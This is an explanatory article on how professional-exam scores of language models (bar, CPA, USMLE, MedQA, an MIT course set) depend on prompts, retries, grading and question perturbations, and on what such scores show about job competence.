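### Choosing the prompt on other questions

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. A prompt's advantage on the first set should carry over to the second if the prompt is really better, and disappear if it was due to luck.

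OpenAI says that for most of the multiple-choice exams it ran itself, it obtained two versions, adjusted its method on one, and then ran the other once for the final score. It had no second version of a biology olympiad or of a set of practice questions for doctors, so it ran each once with a method it had developed on another biology exam. It also reran two mathematics contests after finding a bug that had limited the length of GPT-4's responses.

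OpenAI's collaborators ran the bar exam and used a similar remedy. They took the ranking prompt from their 2022 work, which had used an older model and a different practice exam, and averaged all their runs on the new exam. Selecting prompts or runs is therefore very unlikely to have inflated the 75.7% score.

OpenAI's multiple-choice prompts included worked examples, while the bar exam prompts did not. GPT-4 therefore had more help on the LSAT than on the bar, so extra help from the prompt cannot explain its unusually high bar percentile.

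### From a fail to a pass in accounting

Prompting can also determine whether a model passes. Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is it All Hype?*, tested ChatGPT on several professional accounting exams, including the CPA exam. The original version, which used GPT-3.5 without worked examples, did not pass. The researchers then made three successive changes.

| Version | Gain | Average score |
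|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, no worked examples | none | about 53% |
| GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 | 16.5 points | about 70% |
| Ten worked examples added | 6.6 points | about 76% |
| Calculator and other tools added | 8.9 points | 85.1% |

With all three changes, ChatGPT passed every section of every exam. About half of the 32-point gain came from the newer model, and the rest from the examples and tools. Because the researchers added the changes in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much the tools would have helped GPT-3.5, or how much they would have helped GPT-4 without the examples.

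"ChatGPT fails accounting exams" and "ChatGPT passes accounting exams" were therefore both accurate in 2023, but they described different systems. The last row measures a language model combined with a calculator and other resources. An accounting firm may reasonably want to know this result, since its staff would have those resources too, but it is a less direct comparison with a candidate, who may use only what the exam provides.

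Prompting matters less in some accounting tasks. In *ChatGPT as digital accounting assistant*, experts rated ChatGPT's answers to financial accounting tasks under international and Austrian rules. The model version and the type of task strongly influenced whether an answer was correct, while prompting had a limited effect overall.

### The perfect score at MIT

On June 15, 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had answered every question correctly on a 288-question test drawn from MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The test excluded questions with images.

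GPT-4 also marked the answers, by comparing them with the official solutions. The procedure had these steps:

1. Ask GPT-4 the question without worked examples.
2. Have GPT-4 mark the answer out of five.
3. If the mark is below five, ask again with worked examples, and then with an instruction to reason step by step.
4. If the mark is still below five, ask the model to criticize its answer and improve it.
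5. Repeat the process with the model playing the part of different experts in the subject.

| Stage | Share of questions marked correct |
|---|---|
| No worked examples | 90% |
| Worked examples | 93% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 95% |
| Self-criticism | 97% |
| Different experts | 100% |

Each stage in the table retried only the questions that GPT-4 had not yet got right, so the score could never fall. A later prompt could have raised the total even if it was worse than the first, so the rising scores don't show that the prompts improved. A fair comparison would have required running each prompt on all 288 questions.

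The procedure also used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model kept trying until an answer was marked correct or its attempts ran out. 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (2023), a Chinese news report, reproduces the code, which allowed up to five marked attempts for each of three experts, or 15 in total. One of the follow-up prompts told the model that its previous answer was incorrect.

About 16% of the questions were multiple choice. On a question with four options, someone who guesses at random 15 times will hit the right answer at least once with a probability of

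1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 0.987

On these questions, a model with no knowledge could score close to 100%. On the other questions, each retry gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong answer. If GPT-4, as the grader, wrongly accepted one in ten bad answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would mark about 79% of questions correct even when all 15 attempts were wrong (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

Within days, three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, found further problems. Their *What follows is a critical analysis* reports that the prompts had leaked answers to the model. The program chose worked examples that resembled the test question, and some were so similar that the prompt contained the solution. The students also found at least ten questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so a perfect score is itself evidence that something went wrong with the prompts or the marking.

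The students then tested GPT-4 again without worked examples. Of the first 96 answers that they and outside experts marked, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions. The students called these results preliminary and had not double-checked all the marks.

Zhang and colleagues had reported 90% at this stage, before any retries and before any worked examples could leak an answer, so retries and leaks can account for only the last ten points of the perfect score. Lenient marking by GPT-4 is the most likely explanation for the other 32 points between 58% and 100%, although the students tested only part of the set and may not have reproduced the original prompts exactly.

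The paper was online for nine days. On June 24, three of its authors, all MIT professors, said in a statement quoted by Wccftech (2023) that their co-author Iddo Drori had posted it "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after hearing about problems that needed correction. The statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The withdrawal notice mentions only a lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it, not the retries or the marking.

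The professors' last line is stronger than the evidence supports. The students argued that the paper had not shown that GPT-4 could pass MIT's courses, which leaves open whether it could have.

### When the best prompt is the right one

Researchers can have good reasons to look for the best prompt. Bar candidates typically spend weeks or months preparing and practicing on old questions. A prompt with a few worked examples gives a model a small part of that preparation, so 79.5% is arguably a fairer figure than 70.9% for comparing GPT-4 with candidates. The bare prompt is closer to what someone with a legal question would type, so its score is more relevant to them.

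The best prompt also matters to anyone who wants to know what a system could do for a determined user. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) reports a test of eight prompting strategies on questions from 50 courses at the Swiss university EPFL. The concern was how much coursework students could hand over to a model. GPT-4 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly on average, and at least one strategy produced a correct answer for 85.1% of them.

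The researchers reported both figures, and both are useful. The 65.8% is close to what a student would get by choosing a strategy and submitting the result. To reach 85.1%, the student would have to recognize the correct answer among eight attempts, which requires some knowledge of the subject. The MIT procedure used the official solutions to make that choice for the model, and the result was then reported as the model's own score.

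The EPFL figures also confirm that a model's attempts at a question tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the eight strategies had independently succeeded 65.8% of the time on every question, at least one would have answered correctly on more than 99.9% of them. In fact, all eight failed on about 15%.

Prompts have less room to change the multiple-choice scores of newer models, as Patel and colleagues found with step-by-step reasoning on the finance exams. Luck also has less effect. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 93.5% on the practice bar exam. At that score, the standard error is 1.7 points instead of 3.1, so the best of ten fully independent runs would be only about 2.7 points too high.

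## Did medical licensing scores survive changes to the questions?

In the first widely reported medical result, Kung and colleagues wrote in February 2023 that ChatGPT scored at or near the USMLE pass mark of roughly 60% correct. Because the score was so close, whether ChatGPT passed depended on how the researchers counted its answers.

The researchers started with 376 sample questions from the USMLE website and removed those with images. They say this left 350, but their counts for the three Steps (119, 102 and 122) add up to 343. They asked each question in three formats: without the answer options, as printed, and with an instruction to justify the choice. Two physicians independently marked each answer accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled disagreements.

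In each cell below, the first score leaves out the indeterminate answers and the second counts them as not correct.

| Format | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options removed | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |
| As printed | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| With justification | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |

Six of the nine scores reach 60% when indeterminate answers are excluded, but only one does when they are included. Kung and colleagues also write that ChatGPT scored above 50% on every exam, which is true only when indeterminate answers are excluded.

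With the questions as printed, which is how candidates see them, ChatGPT's Step 1 percentages imply 43 right answers, 34 wrong and 42 indeterminate. A candidate who couldn't decide on those 42 would guess, and with five options would get about eight right. That would raise ChatGPT's score to only about 43%. The same adjustment gives about 58% on both Step 2 CK and Step 3. "Near the passing threshold" is therefore a fair description of the Step 2 CK and Step 3 results, but not of the Step 1 result.

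The passing threshold is approximate. The medical education blog The Sheriff of Sodium, in *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (2020), used the published average and spread of scores to estimate a threshold of about 57% for Step 2 CK. That would put ChatGPT's score on that exam almost exactly at the threshold. ChatGPT also did not take the Step 3 case simulations, which, according to USMLE, can also decide whether a candidate passes.

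Passing is also a low standard for medical students. USMLE reports that 91% of the 25,126 Step 1 candidates from US MD-granting schools passed in 2025, so someone exactly at the pass mark would have outscored only about one in ten of them.

### From 60% to 97%

Other researchers reported a pass on MedQA at about the same time. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024) report that in December 2022 they got 60.2% from Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. They gave it five worked examples and combined 100 sampled answers to each question.

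The pass mark was again 60%, but the MedQA questions had four options instead of five. A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would average 60% with five options and 62.5% with four. Against a 62.5% pass mark, Codex fell just short, and the open model Llama 2, which scored 62.5% in 2023, just passed.

Scores then rose quickly. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) introduced Med-PaLM, a Google model adapted for medicine. Liévin and colleagues report that its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA in 2023 and GPT-4 scored 86.1%, compared with 87% for a human expert.

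*Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA but 68.8% on Medbullets, a similar set of medical questions, and 63.3% on a version of Medbullets with five options instead of four. Medbullets may be harder, but the gap shows how much "passing" can depend on which practice questions a team chooses.

These early studies varied in quality. *The Accuracy and Capability of Artificial Intelligence Solutions in Health Care Examinations* (Waldock, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 studies published up to September 2023 and rated 10 at high risk of bias, 15 as raising some concerns and 7 at low risk. A high risk of bias means that a study's methods leave more room for error, not that its result is necessarily wrong.

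Waldock and colleagues also calculated an average accuracy of 61% across all exams and 51% on USMLE questions. These averages are not very informative because they combine different models and exams. Individual results ranged from 28% on a urology exam to 91% on a Turkish one, and almost none of that variation was due to chance.

The review has its own errors. It lists Med-PaLM 2 at 60%, far below the 86.5% that Liévin and colleagues give. It also lists ChatGPT at 60% on 376 questions in the study by Kung and colleagues, but they removed the image questions and reported no overall score.

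By 2025, leading models scored far above any pass mark. The Japanese study introduced earlier, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, covers 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 national exams.

| Model | All questions | Without images | With images | Difficult questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 97.3% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
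| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| Grok 4 | 95.6% | 97.1% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

All four models passed both exams under the official scoring rules. They also did much better than medical students on the 133 "difficult" questions, which fewer than 70% of students had answered correctly. No model's score differed significantly between the two exams. Newer models had similarly high scores on the German exams described earlier.

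The comparison with human candidates is weaker in some studies. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* (Siam, Varela and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 376 USMLE sample questions. The best, DeepSeek-V3, scored 89% on Step 1, 93% on Step 2 CK and 84% on Step 3. The researchers compared these scores with human averages of 78%, 82% and 76%, which they estimated from official reports and pass marks such as 214 for Step 2 CK. But 214 is a point on USMLE's three-digit scale, and a pass mark doesn't show what share of questions the average candidate answers correctly. The researchers also gave the models an advantage by asking "Are you sure?" after each answer and recording the reply as final.

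### Errors in the answer key

Faulty questions matter more when scores are this high. The Japanese researchers excluded four invalid questions from the 2019 exam. Four questions out of 400 make up one percentage point, which is a third of what a model scoring 97% has left to gain.

Kung and colleagues note that MedQA's questions became public between 2009 and 2020 and that some of the medicine in them is already outdated. A model that follows current guidelines could therefore lose a point for a correct answer.

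If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that made no medical mistakes would score about 97%. A model that scored 99% would have to match some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen the key. A higher score near the top of the scale therefore does not necessarily indicate better medical knowledge.

### Removing the right answer

A perturbation test alters questions without changing the knowledge needed to answer them, and checks whether accuracy falls. Removing a phrase from the answer options should lower accuracy more for a model that has learned to associate that phrase with certain symptoms than for a model that works through the case.

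In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In their published example, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct in each question, and the researchers kept the 68 questions where it was. They then gave six models both versions and asked them to reason step by step.

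| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% (63 of 68) | 83.8% (57) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% (65) | 79.4% (54) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% (60) | 61.8% (42) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% (63) | 58.8% (40) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% (58) | 48.5% (33) | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% (55) | 42.6% (29) | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table, where the counts of correct answers are consistent with one another. The paper's text mixes up the drops in score for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o.

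DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered 63 of the original questions correctly, so an ordinary MedQA score would have made them look equally good. On the altered versions, DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini got only 40.

The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell least. Both are reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four models' scores fell more, even when those models were told to reason step by step.

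Because there were only 68 questions, the exact size of each fall is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Llama's fall runs from 27 to 51 points. The limits of every interval are multiples of 1/74, as if they had been calculated from 74 questions instead of 68, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

DeepSeek-R1's fall is the least certain because the model answered only six fewer questions correctly. If it lost six correct answers and gained none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost seven and gained one, the probability would be about 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The other models' falls are much too large to be due to chance.

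### Would doctors have lost points too?

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning. But recognizing the best option is enough to answer the original, while the altered version requires the test-taker to reject all three remaining options, one of which may look like a reasonable second choice.

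Suppose a candidate can confidently reject any one wrong option 85% of the time, and that these judgments are independent. The chance of rejecting all three is

0.85³ = 0.61

This candidate would choose "None of the other answers" on about 61% of the altered questions, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. But they might do very well on the original questions, where they could recognize the right answer among the options. No doctors or students took the altered test, so it is unknown how far their scores would have fallen.

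The clinician's check also shows that the change can spoil a question, since in 32 of the 100 questions the new option apparently did not become the clear right answer. Many medical questions ask for the most appropriate next step, and when the best step is removed, another may become the most appropriate. Only one clinician judged the remaining 68, and others might have disagreed about a few of them.

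Models may also avoid this kind of option regardless of what they know about the case. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) withheld the image from questions that require one and replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". "Unknown" was arguably the honest answer, but the models' accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points, apparently because they ruled it out and chose among the other options.

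Bedi and colleagues could have tested for such a habit by also replacing a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and keeping the right answer. Because the altered set had no such questions, a model that always chose that option would have scored 100% on it with no medical knowledge.

The test shows that four of the six models often chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis when no right one was listed, but it doesn't prove that the models had only matched patterns. The large differences between models are also informative, because all six answered the same altered questions.

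### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model can score through test-taking skill alone, using questions about an invented organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of the organ's anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote 488 four-option questions between them.

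The tested models had never seen the textbooks, so they could not have known the answers, yet they averaged 64%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the questions without reading the textbooks each scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing.

The researchers then gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer options. It chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when it could see the questions. Its written reasoning shows that in one case it chose the most specific option, on the grounds that exam writers tend to put more detail into the right answer. In others it assumed that the invented diseases would behave like real ones.

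The 64% average is above the 60% often used as the USMLE pass mark, but it doesn't show that a model could pass the real exam on tricks alone. Language models wrote these questions and may have left clues that other language models pick up easily. The physicians found no such clues, and the options DeepSeek-V3 chose did not differ significantly in length from those it rejected, but many subtler clues are possible. Professional examiners may also leave fewer clues.

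Models that did well on MedQA also tended to do well on the Glianorex test, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the differences in models' Glianorex scores. Griot and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical tests. More capable models might also do better on both tests for other reasons, such as drawing sensible analogies with real diseases, which is closer to medical reasoning than to pattern recognition.

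### Brand names for drugs

A milder change leaves the options in place and alters only drug names. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic names with brand names, changing "ibuprofen" to "Advil", for example. Physicians reviewed the new versions and removed questions where the swap caused an error, leaving 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams.

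| Model | MedQA, generic | MedQA, brand | MedMCQA, generic | MedMCQA, brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 88.4% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 72.8% | 78.2% | 66.7% |

Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average across the models in the study. GPT-4 answered nine fewer of the 378 MedQA questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered seven fewer. Neither drop would threaten a pass. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on MedMCQA fell by more than 11 points.

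This test isolates whether a model can apply its knowledge of a drug when the drug appears under another name. When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time, but they were less reliable when they had to make the same match within a clinical question. The test again had no human comparison, and doctors may also be slower to recognize a drug by a name they rarely use.

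One row of the study's results looks wrong. It puts GPT-3.5 at 96.3% on the original MedQA questions, which is higher than GPT-4's score, while the textbook study that tested Medbullets lists GPT-3.5 at 53.6% on MedQA. The possible error does not affect the rows above, but it is a reason to treat small differences in this study with care.

Generic names may help models because they often contain a clue to what the drug does. Many names ending in "-olol", for example, belong to one class of heart drugs. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports a study by the research institute Ai2 of its open model Olmo 3. The model showed little sign of knowing anything specific about 51% to 59% of the drugs tested, and it appeared to rely on part of the name for another 12% to 18%. Brand names usually lack that clue, which could explain some of the losses Gallifant and colleagues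 found, at least among weaker models.

### Withholding the image

Many medical questions come with a scan or photograph. To test whether a correct answer shows that a model can interpret the image, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft removed the images from two sets of questions based on cases in the medical journals NEJM and JAMA.

On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.0% to 65.0%, and GPT-4o from 66.9% to 37.3%. On the JAMA questions, GPT-5 fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

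A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can read scans. Reaching a diagnosis without the image is not necessarily a flaw in the models, because the question text often describes the patient in detail and a good doctor might also do it.

The researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, then tested the models with the images removed. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 37.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the better response.

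The researchers also changed the answer options on the same questions. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

The last row shows that replacing the wrong options with irrelevant ones made the questions much easier when the image was included, as expected, but reduced GPT-5's accuracy to the level of guessing when it was not. The model's earlier advantage over guessing without the image must therefore have depended on the original wrong options, either because it had seen the same set of options before or because they contained clues to the right answer.

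The effect of reordering is less clear. Gu and colleagues treat the 5.7-point fall without the image as a sign that the model relied on the position of the options, but suggest that the 4.6-point rise with the image may be random. The two changes are about the same size, at ten and eight questions. The fall is somewhat more convincing because other models showed it too.

Finally, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Still, both models did much better than chance, so they were using the images to some extent.

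### Has the gap closed?

Models have improved on altered questions as well as on ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues found that newer generations did modestly better even under their stricter conditions. In the test by Bedi and colleagues, the scores of the two reasoning models fell far less than those of the others, and the leading models released since then also reason before they answer. The gap between scores on ordinary and altered questions has therefore probably narrowed, but the six models in that test are now too old for its results to show how much GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would lose.

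Studies from 2026 still find weaknesses. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that shuffling the options changed 59.1% of a medical language model's answers. Random guessing among four options would change about 75%, so the model was not much more stable than chance. It also chose option A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. GPT-5 was much less sensitive to option order when it had the image needed to answer the question, so the 59.1% figure should not be applied to leading models.

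MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from a German machine learning center, says that even the smartest models often fail when researchers stress-test them in realistic medical scenarios. These tests are broader than replacing one answer option, and failing them could reflect several different weaknesses.

Changing the answer format is another way to make shortcuts less useful. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) requires models to give the text of the right answer instead of its letter. For some questions, the model has to select every correct statement from a list. With five statements, at least one of them correct, a random guess has a 1 in 31 chance of being completely right, compared with 1 in 5 on an ordinary five-option question.

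To measure the remaining gap, researchers would need to give the same altered questions to current models and to doctors, and include some questions where "None of the other answers" is wrong. If doctors lost as many points as the models, the drop would more likely be due to the new option than to how the models reason.

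## What does a passing score show about doing the job?

A model can earn its exam score fairly and still be bad at the job the exam licenses people to do. How much the score shows about the model's ability to do that job depends on the exam's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability people assume it measures. The "construct" is that ability, such as legal competence, which examiners can't observe directly and have to infer from a candidate's answers.

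Anyone who goes from a model's exam score to its fitness for the job is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The model got this score on these questions. This requires accurate marking and a published prompt.
2. The model has mastered the exam's subject. It should then do about as well on new and reworded questions.
3. The model has the other skills that people with this score usually have. Researchers would have to test the model for those skills.
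4. The model can do the job competently. This requires evidence from real or realistic work.

Checks on grading, prompts, contamination and wording concern the score and the model's knowledge of the subject. The claim that the model has other skills has the least support, and the claim that it can do the job usually depends on its having those skills.

An exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that two days of writing can't show how well candidates advise clients, gather facts, research new legal issues or negotiate. Examiners can accept this partly because people who have one ability tend to have others, and partly because candidates have usually finished law school. Someone who can analyze an unfamiliar contract dispute can almost certainly remember what a client said yesterday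 and notice that two letters contradict each other. A model may have one of these skills without the others, so researchers have to test for them separately.

The way examiners choose questions makes this problem worse. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, test makers try out new questions on a sample of people and throw out those that don't separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. This removes questions that everybody gets right, so exams contain very little that tests what every candidate can do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis told VentureBeat that a biology exam won't ask whether animals are born, live for a while and die, although anyone running a lab or a barnyard needs to know that they do. A professional exam would therefore probably not reveal that a model lacked some piece of knowledge that all people have.

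### Three accounts of validity

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. They lead to different questions about a model that has passed the bar:

- On the causal account, legal competence has to exist inside the model and cause its score. Researchers can rarely show this, because they have mostly traced narrow behaviors, such as addition, to particular parts of a model.
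- On the inferential account, what matters is whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the score.
- On the nomological account, an ability is defined by its relations to other abilities. Bar scores would be valid if they rose and fell with measures of related skills in the way a theory predicts.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, partly because it is easy to give one model many tests. Researchers could check, for instance, whether models with higher bar scores are also better at interviewing clients. Freiesleben recommends starting from theories of human ability, since readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense. But Freiesleben calls it a "non-trivial assumption" that the relations in those theories also hold in models.

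The inferential account is more directly useful for exam announcements because people disagree mainly about what follows from a score. Few dispute that GPT-4 answered about 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

### The case against exams

The linguist Emily Bender objected that no one had shown that the exams OpenAI used have construct validity for language models, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. She called their use "a scientific failure". The problem is wider than professional exams. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 tests of language models by 29 experts, found recurring weaknesses in what the tests measured and how they scored it.

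Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that a model's training includes so many similar questions that it can answer with shallower reasoning than a person needs. It may then struggle with a new technology or court decision, because its training includes little that is similar. They add that professional exams, especially the bar, overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at.

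Martínez objects more specifically that the UBE tests very general law rather than the law of any one state, so even a perfect score would not show that a model knows the rules a New York lawyer has to apply. Multiple-choice questions are also unlike anything lawyers do at work. Essays are closer, and GPT-4 did worse on those. He also compares GPT-4's performance to taking an open-book exam, because the model was trained on so much text. That is a fair objection to ranking it against candidates who work from memory, but it matters less to a client, who only needs the answer to be right.

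*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares giving human tests to AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison works better for personality tests than for licensing exams. If a model states the hearsay rule correctly, the answer is as correct as a person's, but it leaves doubt about what else the model can do.

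### When a model can define a concept but not use it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this doubt in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A law student who believes that nobody can withdraw an offer will get every question about withdrawn offers wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

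Let H be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, including the mistaken ones, and let c be the correct interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues define a "keystone" as a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

if h is in H, and h agrees with c on every question in S, then h = c

In other words, any person who answers every question in S correctly has understood the concept. But this guarantee covers only interpretations in H. If models can misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, a model could answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages. They state that the exam is valid for models if models and people can interpret the concept in the same set of ways. A weaker condition is enough, which is that every misunderstanding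 a model can have is also one that people can have.

To look for such failures, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, models still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, models answered wrongly about 27% of the time, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

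This is good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign that these models can use a concept than it would be for a person. It is weaker evidence against the bar exam, because most of the exam's questions ask candidates to apply a rule to a set of facts. Mancoridis and colleagues also treat it as true by definition that a person who passes the keystone can use the concept, but many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to recognize it in an anonymous post about a family argument. The seven models tested also include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

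### The case for exams

Exam results are still evidence, although the critics show that they are incomplete. Martínez estimates that GPT-4's percentile on the whole bar exam was 45 to 67 points higher than GPT-3.5's, depending on the comparison group. Even the smallest of these gains is large. Part of the improvement could be better test-taking, as the questions about an invented organ suggest, but GPT-4's written answers were also better.

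Later models kept improving. By early 2026, three general-purpose models scored between 88.5% and 93.5% on the practice bar exam's multiple-choice questions, and other models passed the mock Thai bar exam under blind marking. Such a consistent pattern would be unlikely if the exams measured nothing useful about models.

Understating what models can do is also misleading, as Bowman (2021) warned in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, about a year and a half before GPT-4's release. One of his examples is a 2017 study in which small additions to a text fooled the reading systems of the time. The best of them scored 39 out of 100 on the altered texts. By 2019 a newer system scored 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after summer 2019.

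Bowman thinks such claims do practical harm. A company that sees a system working well will stop listening to researchers who insist it understands nothing, even when they are right that it is biased or dangerous. People who underestimate current systems will also be badly prepared for better ones. His warning applies to most of the medical evidence below, because careful studies take a long time and the models they test are often out of date by the time the results appear.

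### Do exam scores predict good practice in people?

Passing an exam doesn't fully establish that a person can do the job either, though the evidence is better in medicine. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links low marks on two British postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action. It also describes a 2014 American study of doctors trained abroad, which found that patients of doctors with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates a decade later.

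Exam scores can account for only a small part of the variation in such outcomes, though. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality* attributes about 5% of the variation in hospital patients' risk of death to differences between doctors and 12% to differences between hospitals, so even an exam that measured doctors' quality perfectly could account for no more than about 5%.

In law, the link is weaker. For *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (1983), Klein gave 485 bar applicants a two-day test of basic oral and written legal tasks. The bar exam and the practical test measured "similar but not identical skills". More recently, researchers compared the bar scores of 524 new Nevada lawyers with ratings from colleagues, supervisors, judges and the lawyers themselves. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher were rated only about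 2% higher by supervisors and 4% higher by judges, and no differently by colleagues. According to UC Law SF, a law school whose faculty took part, the researchers concluded that the exam is not a robust indicator of a good lawyer.

The Nevada result may understate the link between bar scores and job performance. Everyone in the sample had eventually been admitted to the bar, so the weakest candidates were missing, and the lawyers chose who would rate them. Still, if bar scores predict so little about how well lawyers do their jobs, it would be odd to treat them as strong evidence that a model can do legal work.

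The link between doctors' exam scores and patient safety doesn't automatically apply to models. A doctor with a high score may have safer patients partly because the score reflects years of hard work, and the doctor brings the same diligence to the ward. A model's score doesn't reflect diligence in this sense, so researchers have to measure the model's effect on patients separately.

### From exam questions to patient records

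Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, tried to measure the link directly for models. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each to ten real patient notes from a large hospital. In each note, a doctor had chosen the same drug or diagnosis. They tested models on both the questions and the notes. The last column shows how often a model was right about the patients when it had answered the matching exam question correctly.

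| Model | MedQA | Patient records | Patient records, if the matching question was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

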